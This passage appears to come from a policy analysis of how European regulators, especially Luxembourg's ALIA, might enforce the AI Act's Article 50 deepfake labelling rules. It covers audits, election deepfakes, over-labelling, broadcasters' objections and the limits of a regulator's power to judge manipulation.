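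Platform data would help a regulator enforce labelling. A platform that reads marks can count how many uploads carried one and how many of those it labelled. A regulator could ask for both numbers every month and check them with upload tests. Neither number would include content that had lost its marks. Platforms might also resist sharing the data, as X did when researchers wanted public data.

Random audits would work for known deployers. ALIA could pick 40 of its 418 services each year and ask for the working files behind a month of their adverts. As a market surveillance authority, it would have extra powers under EU product rules. A sample of 40 would give a rough estimate of compliance, with a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, while complaints give no estimate. Services would also have a reason to keep records, because any of them could be audited.

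Regulators could also give priority to elections and fraud, where unlabelled deepfakes do the most harm. But these cases are often the hardest to deal with in time. ALIA's opinion cites a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to admit rigging Slovakia's 2023 election. It appeared the day before the vote, which left too little time to investigate it properly.

Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before the campaign. A regulator could test platforms' labelling six months before the vote and agree with them on a contact for urgent cases. According to ALIA's annual report, Luxembourg's media bill would also let it order platforms, in the three months before a vote, to block political advertisers based outside the EU. That wouldn't stop someone from sharing a fake recording in an unpaid post.

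Article 50 is unlikely to make fraudsters label their deepfakes, since they are already breaking a more serious law. A media regulator that finds a deepfake of a celebrity selling investments should ask the platform to remove the advert and pass the case to the police. Writing a decision about the missing label would take time that the regulator could spend on people who might comply.

### Too many labels

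Stricter enforcement can also make labels less useful. If 50 of 1,000 posts are deepfakes and only those 50 are labelled, a viewer who sees a label knows the post is a deepfake. If publishers who fear penalties also label 450 posts in which AI only cleaned up the sound or adjusted the colours, nine in ten labels will be on harmless posts, and viewers will probably learn to ignore the labels.

Broadcasters have a related objection. VAUNET's *Transparency of media content generated by AI*, from the association of Germany's private broadcasters, argues that the AI Act doesn't require a label on every deepfake sequence in a programme, and that a notice in the opening or closing credits can be enough. The Commission disagrees for programmes that viewers are likely to join partway through. VAUNET seems wrong about closing credits, because viewers would see the notice only after the deepfake. But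 it has a point about documentaries with dozens of short reconstructions, where a small permanent symbol would be less distracting than repeated announcements.

In June 2026 the broadcasting commission of the German states asked the European Commission to consider the special position of radio and of editorially supervised media when interpreting Article 50, according to a reply published by Bavaria's parliament. Labelling is difficult on radio because a spoken notice interrupts the programme, but a fake voice is also harder to recognise when listeners can't see the speaker.

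Labelling real footage as AI-generated is worse than adding an unnecessary label. Platforms may have wrongly labelled 1.5% of the genuine posts in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample. At that rate, they would wrongly label 15,000 of every million genuine posts. A politician filmed taking a bribe could point to the label as proof that the video was fake.

### A public authority that judges what is real

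Article 50 doesn't cover whether content is true or lawful. ALIA acknowledged this limit in its opinion, but argued that the AI Act lets it check whether a deepfake is a prohibited practice, and wanted the bill to make this explicit. Such a practice uses deception that distorts people's behaviour, leaves them unable to make informed decisions and is likely to cause significant harm.

ALIA connected this power with fighting disinformation and protecting elections. Its reading of the Act is plausible, but the power would greatly change its role. ALIA would go from deciding whether a campaign video needs a label to deciding whether the video manipulated voters, which the losing party will nearly always believe. A ban would also stop viewers from judging the video for themselves, as they can when it is labelled.

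At a European meeting in December 2025, ALIA stressed that regulation is different from censorship (Chronicle.lu, 2025). In practice, the difference depends on what the authority can order and who can overrule it. Luxembourg's bill lets people challenge decisions in the administrative court. In Germany, the Rundfunkkommission der Länder (2025) proposed legal limits on the media authorities' use of search tools such as KIVI, because the work affects fundamental rights.

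Separating the two powers would also help. A regulator could decide on its own that a deepfake lacks a label, but it should have to persuade a judge before having a political video taken down as manipulative.
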